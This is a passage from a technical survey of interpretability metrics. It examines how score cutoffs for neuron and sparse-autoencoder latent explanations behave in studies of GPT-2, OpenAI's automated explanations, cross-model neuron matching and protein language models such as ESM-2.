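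The drawback of adding top excerpts is clearest for a neuron that is either on or off. Suppose it is active on 1 token in 1,000, and its explanation predicts activity on all of those tokens and on 1% of the rest. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the neuron is active on 1,000, and the explanation wrongly predicts activity on another 9,990. Ten out of eleven predictions of activity are wrong, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.30.

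In general, if an explanation covers every active token and wrongly includes a share e of the inactive ones, and p is the share of active tokens in the sample, then

r² = p(1 − e) / (p + e(1 − p))

The neuron and the explanation are the same in every row below, and only the sample changes.

| Sample | Active tokens | Correct among predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.1% | 9% | 0.30 |
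| Five top and five random excerpts, one active token per top excerpt | 0.8% | 46% | 0.67 |
| The same, three active tokens per top excerpt | 2.4% | 71% | 0.84 |
| Half of all tokens active | 50% | 99% | 0.99 |

The last row is more extreme than what Bills and colleagues did, because they took half of the excerpts, not half of the tokens, from the top. But three active tokens per top excerpt are enough to take this explanation past 0.8. To reach 0.8 on ordinary text, it could wrongly include no more than 0.056% of the inactive tokens. With top-and-random sampling and three active tokens per top excerpt, it could include 1.3%, over twenty times as many. (Real activations vary in strength, and strong ones have more influence on a correlation, so the figures for a real neuron will differ.)

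EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on explaining SAE latents, gives an example of this kind of error. A latent is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation is only "the word 'stop'". This covers every active token but also many inactive ones. Five random excerpts will often contain no "stop", in which case they can't expose the mistake.

Atkinson and Feucht defend top-and-random sampling because neurons are rarely active, which makes random samples unrepresentative. They add that a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may not have a simple explanation that covers all its behaviour, so it can still be useful to check whether the method explains the strongest part. This is consistent with how OpenAI describes a score of 0.8, which refers only to top-activating behaviour. The score does not measure how well the explanation works on ordinary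 text. OpenAI's code notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, link to a separate list of neurons that score high on random text and comment that these may be monosemantic, meaning that they respond to a single concept. The random-only score is more relevant to that kind of claim.

### Testing the explanations above 0.8

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all strings that fit the explanation and on no others, and counted any activation above zero as active.

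The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, to check whether the neuron was active on them. For the second, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and excluded the wrong or ambiguous ones.

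On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations. Of the strings that activated them, 50% fit the explanation. The F1 is 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. They use "precision" for the 64% figure and "recall" for the 50% figure, the same reversed naming that Oikarinen and colleagues use.

The explanation "days of the week" has both kinds of error. Its neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it wasn't active on days that didn't follow "on". It seems to respond to certain nouns in places where a day often appears. Huang and colleagues looked at 100 explanations whose neurons were also active on text the explanation didn't cover. In at least six, the neuron was active on the opposite of what the explanation described. One, explained as "small or minor changes", had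 similar activations for big changes. In most cases, though, the extra activity had no clear relation to the explanation.

OpenAI could object that the test counts an activation barely above zero the same as a very strong one, while its explanations are only supposed to cover the strongest. This could account for some of the activity that the explanations don't cover. It doesn't explain why over a third of the strings that fit an explanation failed to produce even a weak activation. A higher activation threshold could only lower the 64% that did produce one.

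The choice of strings also matters. GPT-3.5 listed different words that fit an explanation, so a rare word counted as much as a common one. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but not "2001", and an explanation that names both years. Half of their test strings would be "2001", so the explanation would be wrong on half of them. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts include one only about 0.5% of the time, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect correlation.

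Both figures are correct, but for different populations of text. An explanation that fails on rare strings can still be good enough for describing what the neuron usually does on ordinary text, but not for predicting its behaviour on unusual input. OpenAI warns that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the sample.

Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 would probably not have selected better explanations, because the F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score among the 300 neurons. This is little evidence about scores below 0.8, since all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation that is clear over the full range of scores can be weak or absent within such a narrow one.

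Huang and colleagues conclude that it would be risky to rely on the explanations for further work, and a separate test of whether the neurons affect the model's output didn't make them more confident. They also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for such explanations. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain "related to", and it is hard to say, for example, what counts as a food item related to pizza. An explanation that vague has no definite error rate until someone decides which strings fit it.

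### Testing the scores

To examine the scoring methods, Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the evaluations from 19 earlier studies in a common form, as a comparison between a list of activations and a list of concept labels. This gave them 18 scores to test. They then applied the two tests from the first section to neurons from image and language models and to simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. One test deletes half of the concept's labels, and the other adds as many false labels as there are true ones.

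To pass, a score rescaled to a range of 0 to 1 had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. Only five of the 18 scores passed, including Pearson correlation on an ordinary sample. Pearson correlation failed when half of the sample came from highly activating inputs.

To see why, suppose that a concept is present in 0.1% of inputs and a neuron is active on exactly those inputs, so that every score starts at 1. The top-and-random sample has 25 active inputs and 25 random ones.

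| Score | Half the labels deleted | False labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, ordinary sample | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, inputs with the concept against inputs without | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, active inputs against inactive ones | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Pearson, top-and-random sample | 0.58 | 0.999 |

Both versions of AUROC fail because the concept is rare, but they fail different tests. The first hardly falls when half of the true labels are removed, because the unlabelled active inputs make up only about 0.05% of the inputs now counted as lacking the concept. The second hardly falls when the false labels are added, because they cover only 0.1% of the inactive inputs.

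Top-and-random correlation fails because the false labels are almost never in the sample. Each of the 25 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of having a false label, so about 97.5% of samples contain none, and the score stays at 1. In experiments on real networks, adding false labels lowered top-and-random correlation for 60% of the neurons and ordinary correlation for 99.9%. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why explanations with very high scores did so poorly in Huang and colleagues' test.

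A second experiment used neurons whose correct concept is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every neuron-concept pair and measured how reliably the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation did best at 0.88, and F1 and IoU reached 0.81. Top-and-random correlation reached 0.66, though some of that gap may come from noise, since it used only 50 inputs per neuron.

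Human ratings often have the same weakness. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most of them only check whether an explanation fits the inputs with the highest activations. Raters judged Network Dissection's labels this way too. A rater who sees only these inputs can't notice others that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses crowdsourced raters to evaluate explanations by correlation.

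The 0.8 cutoff can't simply carry over to a better sample, though we still don't know where the cutoff should be. In the example above, an explanation that covers every active token and wrongly includes 1% of the rest scores 0.30 on ordinary text. A researcher who kept the cutoff at 0.8 there would reject many explanations that are good enough to be useful leads.

### The same neurons with another simulator

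Lee and colleagues used a much lower cutoff than OpenAI's for their experiments with different prompts. They called a neuron "interpretable" if OpenAI had given its explanation a score above 0.35. They then had GPT-4 write new explanations for randomly selected neurons from this group, using OpenAI's original prompt. They scored these explanations with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator because they couldn't get the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. The new explanations scored 0.23 on average, well below the 0.35 cutoff used to select the neurons.

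The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop. But randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.12, not far below OpenAI's overall average of 0.15, whereas the selected neurons lost at least a third of their score. Some of the selected neurons had presumably passed 0.35 by luck, so their first scores were too high, as happens with any cutoff on a noisy score. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's published explanations had also gone through extra rounds of revision. Lee and colleagues warn that the selection favours the original prompt with GPT-4.

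Five of the paper's authors also used the activations in OpenAI's online viewer to rate explanations for neurons with scores above 0.35, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. GPT-4's explanations with the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5, so an explanation can look convincing to a person even when its simulation score is far below 0.8.

Researchers still use this kind of score for SAE latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), Gemini Flash predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and the simulation score is again the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. The paper attributes most of the variance in automated explanation scores to choices in the pipeline. If the pipeline can change scores that much, counts of latents above 0.8 are comparable only when they come from the same pipeline.

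## Universal neurons: an excess correlation of 0.5 between models

An association score can also compare a neuron with neurons in another network, which requires no concept labels or written explanations. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared language models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They expected neurons that reappear in different training runs to be more likely to respond to a single nameable thing. They called a neuron universal if its *excess correlation*, the correlation with its best match in the other models minus a baseline, was above 0.5.

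### From best match to excess correlation

The main experiment used five versions of GPT2-medium, called a to e. The model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 neurons in total. The score for a neuron in model a takes five steps:

1. Run 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, through models a and b. Leave out padding, line breaks and the marker at the start of each passage.
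2. Correlate the neuron's activations with those of every neuron in b, whatever its layer, and keep the highest correlation.
3. Multiply the activations of each layer in b by a random matrix, which turns its 4,096 neurons into 4,096 random mixtures of them. Keep the neuron's highest correlation with any mixture.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.
5. Repeat with c, d and e, and average the four differences.

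As a formula, the excess correlation of neuron i is

excess(i) = ¼ Σₘ ( maxⱼ r(i, j) − maxₖ r(i, k) )

where m runs over the four other models, j over the neurons of model m, and k over its random mixtures. Each pair of models has about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons. (Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so Gurnee and colleagues kept running sums instead.)

### Why subtract a baseline

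Luck barely inflates the result, even though taking the best of 98,304 candidates is a form of multiple testing. With 100 million independent tokens, correlations between unrelated neurons would have a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the highest of 98,304 would typically be 4.4 standard deviations above zero, or 0.0004. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, but the passages were at most 512 tokens long, so there were at least 195,000 of them. Even if each passage counted as a single observation, the best chance match would have a correlation of only about 0.01. Correlations between rarely active neurons don't follow the normal curve, but a neuron active on only 100 tokens would have to share about 50 of them with another such neuron to reach 0.5.

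The baseline instead removes correlation that comes from structure shared across a layer. Many neurons may respond partly to the same broad signal, such as the kind of document or the position in the passage. Two neurons in different models then correlate even if they otherwise have nothing in common. A random mixture of a layer's neurons also contains the broad signal, but very little of any one neuron. If a mixture correlates with a neuron as strongly as its best match does, the match is no evidence that the other model has a neuron of the same kind. (Network Dissection's rotation test used the same idea.)

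A simplified example shows how much the baseline can vary. Suppose model b contains an exact copy of the neuron, and the 4,096 neurons in the copy's layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The best mixture has a correlation of about 0.06 with the neuron, so the excess is 0.94. If one broad signal accounts for 10% of every neuron's variance, the baseline rises to about 0.25. At 25%, the baseline is about 0.45, and the excess falls to 0.55 even though the copy is still exact.

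The correlation a neuron needs to reach an excess of 0.5 therefore depends on its baseline. A neuron with a baseline of 0.45 fails even if its best match has a correlation of 0.94, while one with a baseline of 0.06 passes with a correlation of 0.57, which accounts for about a third of its variance. Subtracting the baseline makes sense if the purpose is to find neurons that other models reproduce individually, but it makes the cutoff harder to pass for neurons that follow broad signals.

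### The neurons above 0.5

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. They use 0.5 throughout and report these results:

| Model | Neurons | Above 0.5 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

(The paper prints 1.23% for GPT2-medium, but 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%.)

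Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, which would explain the gap between the two GPT2 models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M, a model from EleutherAI, has as many neurons as GPT2-small. These two models differ in their training data, how they encode word positions and whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

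The average over four models could hide a neuron with two excellent matches and two poor ones, but such neurons seem to be rare. For GPT2-medium neurons above the cutoff, the best match's correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the model where it was highest than in the model where it was lowest. The search covered all layers, but best matches tended to be at a similar depth in the other network.

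Compared with the rest of their layer, the neurons above the cutoff typically have large weights and a strongly negative input bias, a constant that keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong enough to overcome it, so they are active less often. Their values before the activation function are usually negative but occasionally very high, so their distribution has a long tail on one side. The other neurons' values roughly follow a normal curve. Gurnee and colleagues expect the long-tailed pattern in neurons that respond to one specific thing.

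The subtraction may account for part of this difference. A neuron that is active on a few specific tokens has little in common with the broad signals in a layer, so its baseline should be low and the cutoff easier to reach. Gurnee and colleagues do find that the most frequently active neurons have low excess correlations. Reporting the best-match correlations separately for rarely and frequently active neurons would show how much of the difference comes from the baseline.

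Many of the universal neurons have simple descriptions. The most common type is active on one word or part of a word. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, position in the passage, negation, or places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron above the cutoff is most active on the letter itself and somewhat active on tokens that start with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for these types only among neurons above 0.5, so their search doesn't show how many similar neurons lie below it. Some of the other eight letters may have a neuron just below the cutoff.

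### What happens at 0.4 and 0.6

A follow-up paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), gives the percentage of neurons that passed each of several other cutoffs. Nandan, Chou and colleagues examined the five versions of GPT2-small at three points in training, and also removed universal neurons to test their effect on the output.

| Cutoff | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps | Neurons at 300,000 steps |
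|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58% | 10.99% | 11.33% | about 4,180 |
| 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.56% | 5.71% | about 2,100 |
| 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.35% | 2.41% | about 890 |

Each increase of 0.1 in the cutoff removes at least half of the remaining neurons. The scores show no sign of a gap between 0.4 and 0.6. Such a gap might exist if universal neurons were a distinct group, and any cutoff within it would give about the same count. A statement such as "about 5% of neurons are universal" therefore depends almost entirely on the cutoff.

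Comparisons between the columns depend much less on the cutoff. From 100,000 to 300,000 steps, the share of universal neurons grew by 18% at a cutoff of 0.4 and by about 20% at 0.5 and 0.6. At all three cutoffs, universal neurons become more common during training, and most neurons in GPT2-small aren't universal. Gurnee and colleagues cite the second result as evidence against treating single neurons as the basic unit of analysis.

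The 5.71% is not directly comparable to the first study's 4.16% because the cutoff was applied differently. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's excess over the four other models and then applied the cutoff. Nandan and colleagues applied it separately for each model and averaged the four percentages. Suppose a neuron has an excess of 0.55 with one model and 0.45 with each of the other three. Its average is 0.475, so it falls below the cutoff in the first study, but it counts in one of the four comparisons in the follow-up.

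The opposite can also happen, but it should be less common. At 300,000 steps, 5.6% of neurons scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and 3.3% scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Variation between models moves more neurons above the cutoff than below it because more neurons start just below it. Scoring each model separately therefore probably raises the percentage.

Nandan and colleagues also used different text, 5 million tokens from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The smaller sample adds little noise. Even if every 512 tokens counted as one observation, the best chance match would have a correlation of about 0.04, and the baseline would rise by a similar amount. The last checkpoint was three quarters of the way through training, but the share was still rising, so the remaining quarter is unlikely to explain why the first study found fewer. The scoring rule seems the more likely reason,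 though nobody has published both scores for the same activations.

### Matching without a minimum correlation

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) matches neurons between models without requiring a minimum correlation. Two neurons match if they are *mutual nearest neighbours*, meaning that each is the neuron in its own model that correlates most with the other. The paper calls the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons, a term from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier study of vision models.

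This rule is stricter than a best match in one direction. If ten neurons in model a all have the same best match in b, at most one of them can be part of a mutual pair, but all ten could have an excess correlation above 0.5. *SharedSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs for several language models, similarly notes that because latents' best matches can share a partner, their average correlation is an upper bound on the average for any one-to-one pairing.

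Dravid and colleagues matched models of similar size from different families, at several sizes. Their language models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and each comparison used about 10 million tokens of the Pile. Because different models split text into different tokens, the researchers kept only the token boundaries that both models shared and averaged the activations between them. For vision, they matched an image generator with an image-recognition model on 50,000 generated images.

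The number of matches followed a power law,

matches = c × N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models and c is a constant that depends on the model families. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. One exception was DINOv3, a vision model whose matches didn't increase steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect the extra constraints that its training places on internal activations.

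### Controls for mutual matching

Mutual matching by itself does little to rule out chance matches. Suppose the correlations between two models with N neurons each were independent random numbers. A pair is mutual if its correlation is the highest of the 2N − 1 that involve either neuron, so the expected number of mutual pairs is N²/(2N − 1), or about half of N. Two models with 40,000 neurons each would have about 20,000 matches even if no neuron in one corresponded to any neuron in the other. This would happen even though the correlations were all tiny, because matching depends only on their order.

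Two controls show that real activations behave very differently. Dravid and colleagues first matched untrained networks with random weights and found only a small number of matches, with no consistent increase in larger models. They then shuffled the token positions in one of the trained models being compared, so that each neuron kept its range of activations but no longer responded to the same text as the other model. This left roughly 20 to 100 matches. The number is probably so far below half of N because neurons within a model are correlated with one another, so many share the same best match.

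These controls make it unlikely that the power law comes from the matching procedure, but they don't replace the rotated baseline. Shuffling destroys every connection between the models, including broad signals such as document type, and untrained networks haven't learned such signals. So neither control would reveal it if two trained neurons were mutual nearest neighbours because both follow a broad signal a little more closely than other neurons do.

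Separate evidence suggests that the matches are meaningful. On average, Rosetta Neurons became more selective in larger models, while other neurons didn't. In one test, Dravid and colleagues used a single neuron to pick out JavaScript from code in six programming languages. A Rosetta Neuron scored an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript and 0.06 for random selection. The difference is large, but the test compared only one neuron of each kind.

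### How strong the matches are

Dravid and colleagues don't report measured correlations for their matched pairs. Their appendix has only a theoretical formula. Assume that both neurons respond to one common feature and that the rest of their activity is unrelated. If the feature accounts for a share p of the variance in one neuron and q in the other, their correlation is

r = √(p × q)

If a feature accounts for half the variance of a neuron in each of two models, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.5. If it accounts for 75% of the variance in both, the correlation is 0.75, and at 90% it is 0.9. In the theory, a feature counts as detectable only if it accounts for more than half the variance of a neuron in each model, because only one feature can account for that much of a neuron's variance.

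This comes close to a principled reason for a correlation cutoff of 0.5, but it applies to the correlation itself, not to the excess over a baseline. It also works in only one direction. If the feature accounts for more than half the variance of each neuron, their correlation must be above 0.5, but shares of 90% and 30% also give 0.52, so a correlation above 0.5 doesn't guarantee a share above half in both. The matching procedure doesn't enforce this cutoff either, and accepts a pair with a correlation of 0.2 if neither neuron has a better partner.

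The theory also predicts that the number of features with a correlation above r is proportional to (1 − r)^α, where α is the exponent of the power law. A stricter cutoff would therefore remove the same fraction of neurons at every model size and leave the exponent unchanged. With an exponent of 0.6, raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 should remove about a third of the neurons.

The counts from GPT2-small fall much faster. Raising the cutoff on excess correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 removed 79% of the neurons at 300,000 steps. If the baseline were 0.2 for every neuron, this would be the same as raising the cutoff on the correlation itself from 0.6 to 0.8. The comparison is rough, because real baselines vary and Dravid and colleagues designed their theory to explain growth with model size, but it is still a reason not to use the formula to estimate how strongly real matched pairs correlate.

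### A cutoff on rank

Mutual matching uses a cutoff on rank instead of correlation. Dravid and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which each neuron only has to be among the other's k most correlated neurons. The number of matches increased with k, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. As with excess correlation, the cutoff affects the count much more than the trend.

A cutoff on rank instead misses links between near-duplicate neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among universal neurons, including several that are active on the same word. Suppose two models each have five neurons for a word, and all 25 correlations between them are close to 0.9. If small random differences decide the order, mutual matching will find 25/9 pairs on average, or just under three. The other neurons go unmatched because each has several almost equally strong matches. A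 neuron with only one weakly correlated partner can still pass. If larger models have more duplicates, this would also make their matched share look smaller. The results for larger values of k suggest that duplicates don't explain the whole trend.

Dravid and colleagues could address both weaknesses with the data they already have. They could report the correlation of each matched pair, which would let readers exclude the weak pairs. They could also match one trained model against randomly rotated layers of another, which would show how many mutual pairs result from broad shared signals.

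## Protein language models: matching latents to annotations at F1 above 0.5

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common types. A protein language model learns from millions of these chains, usually by predicting amino acids that have been hidden. Biologists have already done much of the labelling that researchers need to interpret such a model. Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain by hand, records, for example, which stretch of a protein forms a zinc finger and which amino acids take part in a chemical reaction.

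Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used these annotations to label SAE latents. They matched a latent to a concept if the F1 was above 0.5, but they changed how recall is calculated in F1, which affects which matches pass the cutoff.

### From activations to a match

They studied a small version of ESM-2, with six layers of 320 neurons each, and trained SAEs with 10,240 latents per layer. They also drew 50,000 proteins at random from Swiss-Prot and used half to find matches and half to check them. The 433 concepts each had more than 10 annotated stretches or more than 1,500 amino acids in the first half. The procedure for a layer has five steps:

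1. Rescale each latent's activations so that the highest is 1.
2. Turn them into on/off values at five activation thresholds: 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
3. Compute the F1 of every latent with every concept on the first half of the proteins, and keep the threshold that gives the highest F1.
4. Select the pairs with an F1 above 0.5.
5. Compute the F1 of the selected pairs on the second half, and count those that are above 0.5 again.

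The two parts of the F1 use different units:

precision = active amino acids inside the concept ÷ all active amino acids

recall = domains with at least one active amino acid ÷ all domains

A domain here is any single annotated stretch, from one amino acid to several hundred. Simon and Zou made the change because latents are often narrower than annotations. One latent is active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains, so its ordinary F1 is 0.02, compared with 1 when recall is counted by domain.

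The change also makes the cutoff easier to reach. A latent that is active at least once in every domain passes with a precision of just over one third, so almost two thirds of its activity can lie outside the concept. Long domains also make chance matches likely. An unrelated latent that is active on 1% of positions would be active at least once in 87% of domains that are 200 amino acids long. If the concept is rare, the latent still scores close to zero because its precision is so low. If the concept covered a third of all positions, however, the latent would score 0.48, compared with 0.02 under ordinary recall.

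### Twenty-two million comparisons

Each layer involves 10,240 × 433 × 5 scores, or about 22 million. Simon and Zou also trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one whose best latents scored highest on part of the first half. With so many scores to choose from, some will be high by chance.

Suppose a latent-concept pair has a true F1 of 0.45 at all five thresholds, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05. One measurement will exceed 0.5 about 16% of the time, but the best of five independent measurements will exceed it 58% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the thresholds share most of their data. Searching over many latents and concepts adds to the problem, because if each unrelated pair had a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing, the 4.4 million pairs in a layer would produce about 44 false matches.

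Remeasuring the selected pairs on the second half of the proteins removes most of this. The expected number of false matches would fall from 44 to 0.0004. The pair with a true F1 of 0.45 would again have a 16% chance of passing, so it would pass both times only 9% of the time. The matches that Simon and Zou count passed both times, so their totals are much more trustworthy than totals from a single sample.

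They don't say whether they applied the threshold chosen on the first half to the second. If they chose the best of five thresholds again, the pair at 0.45 would pass on both halves 33% of the time.

They also split the proteins at random, so close relatives can end up in different halves. A latent that follows one protein family will then score well in both, even if it fails on the rest of the concept. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked their own data for this in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* and found that only 18 of 486 proteins shared more than 30% of their sequence with a protein in the training data. Relatives should be far more common in a sample of 50,000. Assigning each family entirely to one half would solve the problem.

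### Latents, neurons and shuffled weights

Simon and Zou ran the same search on individual neurons and on SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

| | Latents | Neurons | Latents, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches in the layer with the most | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

(*From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives 2,309 latents instead of 2,548.)

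Much of the gap in the second row exists because there are 32 times as many latents as neurons, as the first row shows. About 25% of the latents and 14% of the neurons have a match. The number of concepts matched is a better comparison because, like Network Dissection's count of unique detectors, it ignores duplicates. The latents match almost ten times as many concepts as the neurons do.

The activation thresholds may have put the neurons at a disadvantage, though. Latents are zero most of the time, whereas a neuron's values usually cluster near the middle of its range. If the values follow a normal curve spanning five standard deviations on either side of the mean, the thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 mark 50%, 16% and 0.1% of positions. None of these is close to the 1% that would suit a concept found at 1% of positions. A neuron that signals a concept with unusually low values also has little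 chance of matching it.

Jedryszek and colleagues used percentile thresholds, which adapt to each component's values. They studied Boltz-1, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In the trunk, the first part of the model, the best latent for a concept beat the best neuron by only about 0.03 in F1. The latents were much better at identifying amino acid types, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.36 for neurons. The model and the SAEs also differed from those in the ESM-2 comparison, so this doesn't show that the thresholds caused the gap in ESM-2. Repeating the ESM-2 comparison with percentile thresholds would be easy.

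For the control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each set of weights, trained new SAEs and repeated the search. They found no matches, compared with thousands before. They tried only six SAE settings per layer instead of 20, but that can hardly explain the difference. The result is good evidence that chance doesn't produce matches above 0.5, even in 22 million comparisons. It also rules out some less obvious shortcuts. For instance, disulfide bonds form between cysteines, so if more than a third of all cysteines had that annotation, a latent that simply detected cysteine would match "disulfide bond" even if the model had learned nothing about bonds.

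Hundreds of latents in the shuffled model did match a single amino acid type at the same cutoff. The shuffled model still gives each type its own set of input values, so an SAE can recover the type without the model having learned it. SAEs on randomised language models behave similarly. An F1 of 0.99 for glycine shows that a latent detects glycine, but not that ESM-2 learned anything about proteins. The control supports the Swiss-Prot matches as a group, and it is a reason to leave amino acid types out of the count.

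### Ten latents for one concept

The same cutoff can also miss a concept that the latents represent perfectly. Suppose a concept covers 1% of all positions, and ten latents are each active on a different tenth of those positions and nowhere else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and an ordinary recall of 0.1, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18

With on/off activations, the correlation is

r = √( (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.999) ) = 0.31

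No latent scores above 0.5 on either measure, although combining all ten would give a perfect score on both. If k latents divide a concept evenly, each has an F1 of 2/(k + 1) and a correlation of about 1/√k. An F1 cutoff of 0.5 therefore misses any even split among three or more latents, and a correlation cutoff of 0.5 misses even splits among four or more.

Counting recall by domain can rescue these latents. With perfect precision, a latent passes if it touches more than a third of the domains, so the result depends on how the latents divide the concept:

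| How ten latents divide the concept | Domains each latent touches | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes a different part of every domain | 100% | 1.00 |
| Random positions, domains of 10 amino acids | 65% | 0.79 |
| Random positions, domains of 4 amino acids | 34% | 0.51 |
| Random positions, domains of 3 amino acids | 27% | 0.43 |
| Each takes a tenth of the domains, whole | 10% | 0.18 |
| Any division, domains of 1 amino acid | 10% | 0.18 |

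Both kinds of division occur in ESM-2. Simon and Zou describe three latents that are active on different parts of the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes, and domain-level recall suits these well. They also found three latents for enzymes that attach sugars, one of which was barely active on the proteins that most activated the other two. Domain-level recall doesn't help when latents specialise in different proteins. Divisions seem common, since the 2,548 matches cover at most 143 concepts, an average of at least 17 per concept.

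Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found candidates for missed links. They showed a language model five pieces of protein, four that activated a latent and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Of 141 latents, 17 passed this test at least half the time. Ten of the 17 were active on only a small share of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid, and none of the ten had an F1 above 0.21 for that amino acid. But for nine of the ten, annotations or sequence data supported a language model's description of where the latent was active, such as "zinc coordination".

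The cutoff is right to reject "histidine" as a label for a latent that ignores most histidines. The trouble is that even the correct label can fail. One of the ten latents responds to the histidine in a three-amino-acid motif found in kinases. It is active on about 17 positions, nine of which belong to the motif, and the motif occurs 23 times in the data. Its F1 for the motif is 2 × 9 / (17 + 23) = 0.45. For one of the zinc latents, the published figures imply a precision of 0.70 and a recall of about 0.26 among the relevant amino acids, or an F1 of 0.38. There were four zinc latents in total, so this may be a split concept, though Jedryszek and Crook don't report how much their activity overlaps. (Both calculations use a single activation threshold, and the best of several could give a higher F1.)

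### When the annotation is missing

Swiss-Prot is incomplete, so some activations that count as errors are correct. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activated a latent for the Nudix box, a short motif, but had no Nudix box annotation in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists the motif in that protein.

Gaps like this can change the score a lot. Jedryszek and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Boltz-1 to detect helices and strands, two common shapes in proteins. The F1 for helices was 0.41 with Swiss-Prot's labels and 0.85 with labels from a program that classifies every amino acid from the protein's structure. About 90% of the helix "false positives" under Swiss-Prot's labels were helices according to the program. The F1 for strands rose from 0.33 to 0.83. A cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected both classifiers under Swiss-Prot's labels and accepted both under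 the program's.

Complete labels also raise the chance level for F1. In one of their test sets, helices make up about 46% of an average protein. A component that was active at every position would have an F1 of about 0.63 for helices, so a score above 0.5 would not show that a component tracks them.

A latent can also follow a pattern that nobody has annotated. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 latents and then predict each latent's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, although the sample deliberately included many strongly activating proteins. The accuracy of a description was almost uncorrelated with the latent's F1 for Swiss-Prot concepts (r = 0.11), so a latent that fails the cutoff may still be easy to describe.

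### Keeping or replacing 0.5

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) kept the cutoff and the domain-level recall but moved to a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. They tested 476 concepts with two kinds of SAE, each with 20,480 latents.

| Model and SAE | Concepts matched | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Matryoshka | 233 (48.9%) | 2,677 |
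| 3 billion parameters, TopK | 233 (48.9%) | 2,461 |
| 8 million parameters, Matryoshka | 72 (15.1%) | 287 |
| 8 million parameters, TopK | 95 (20.0%) | 844 |

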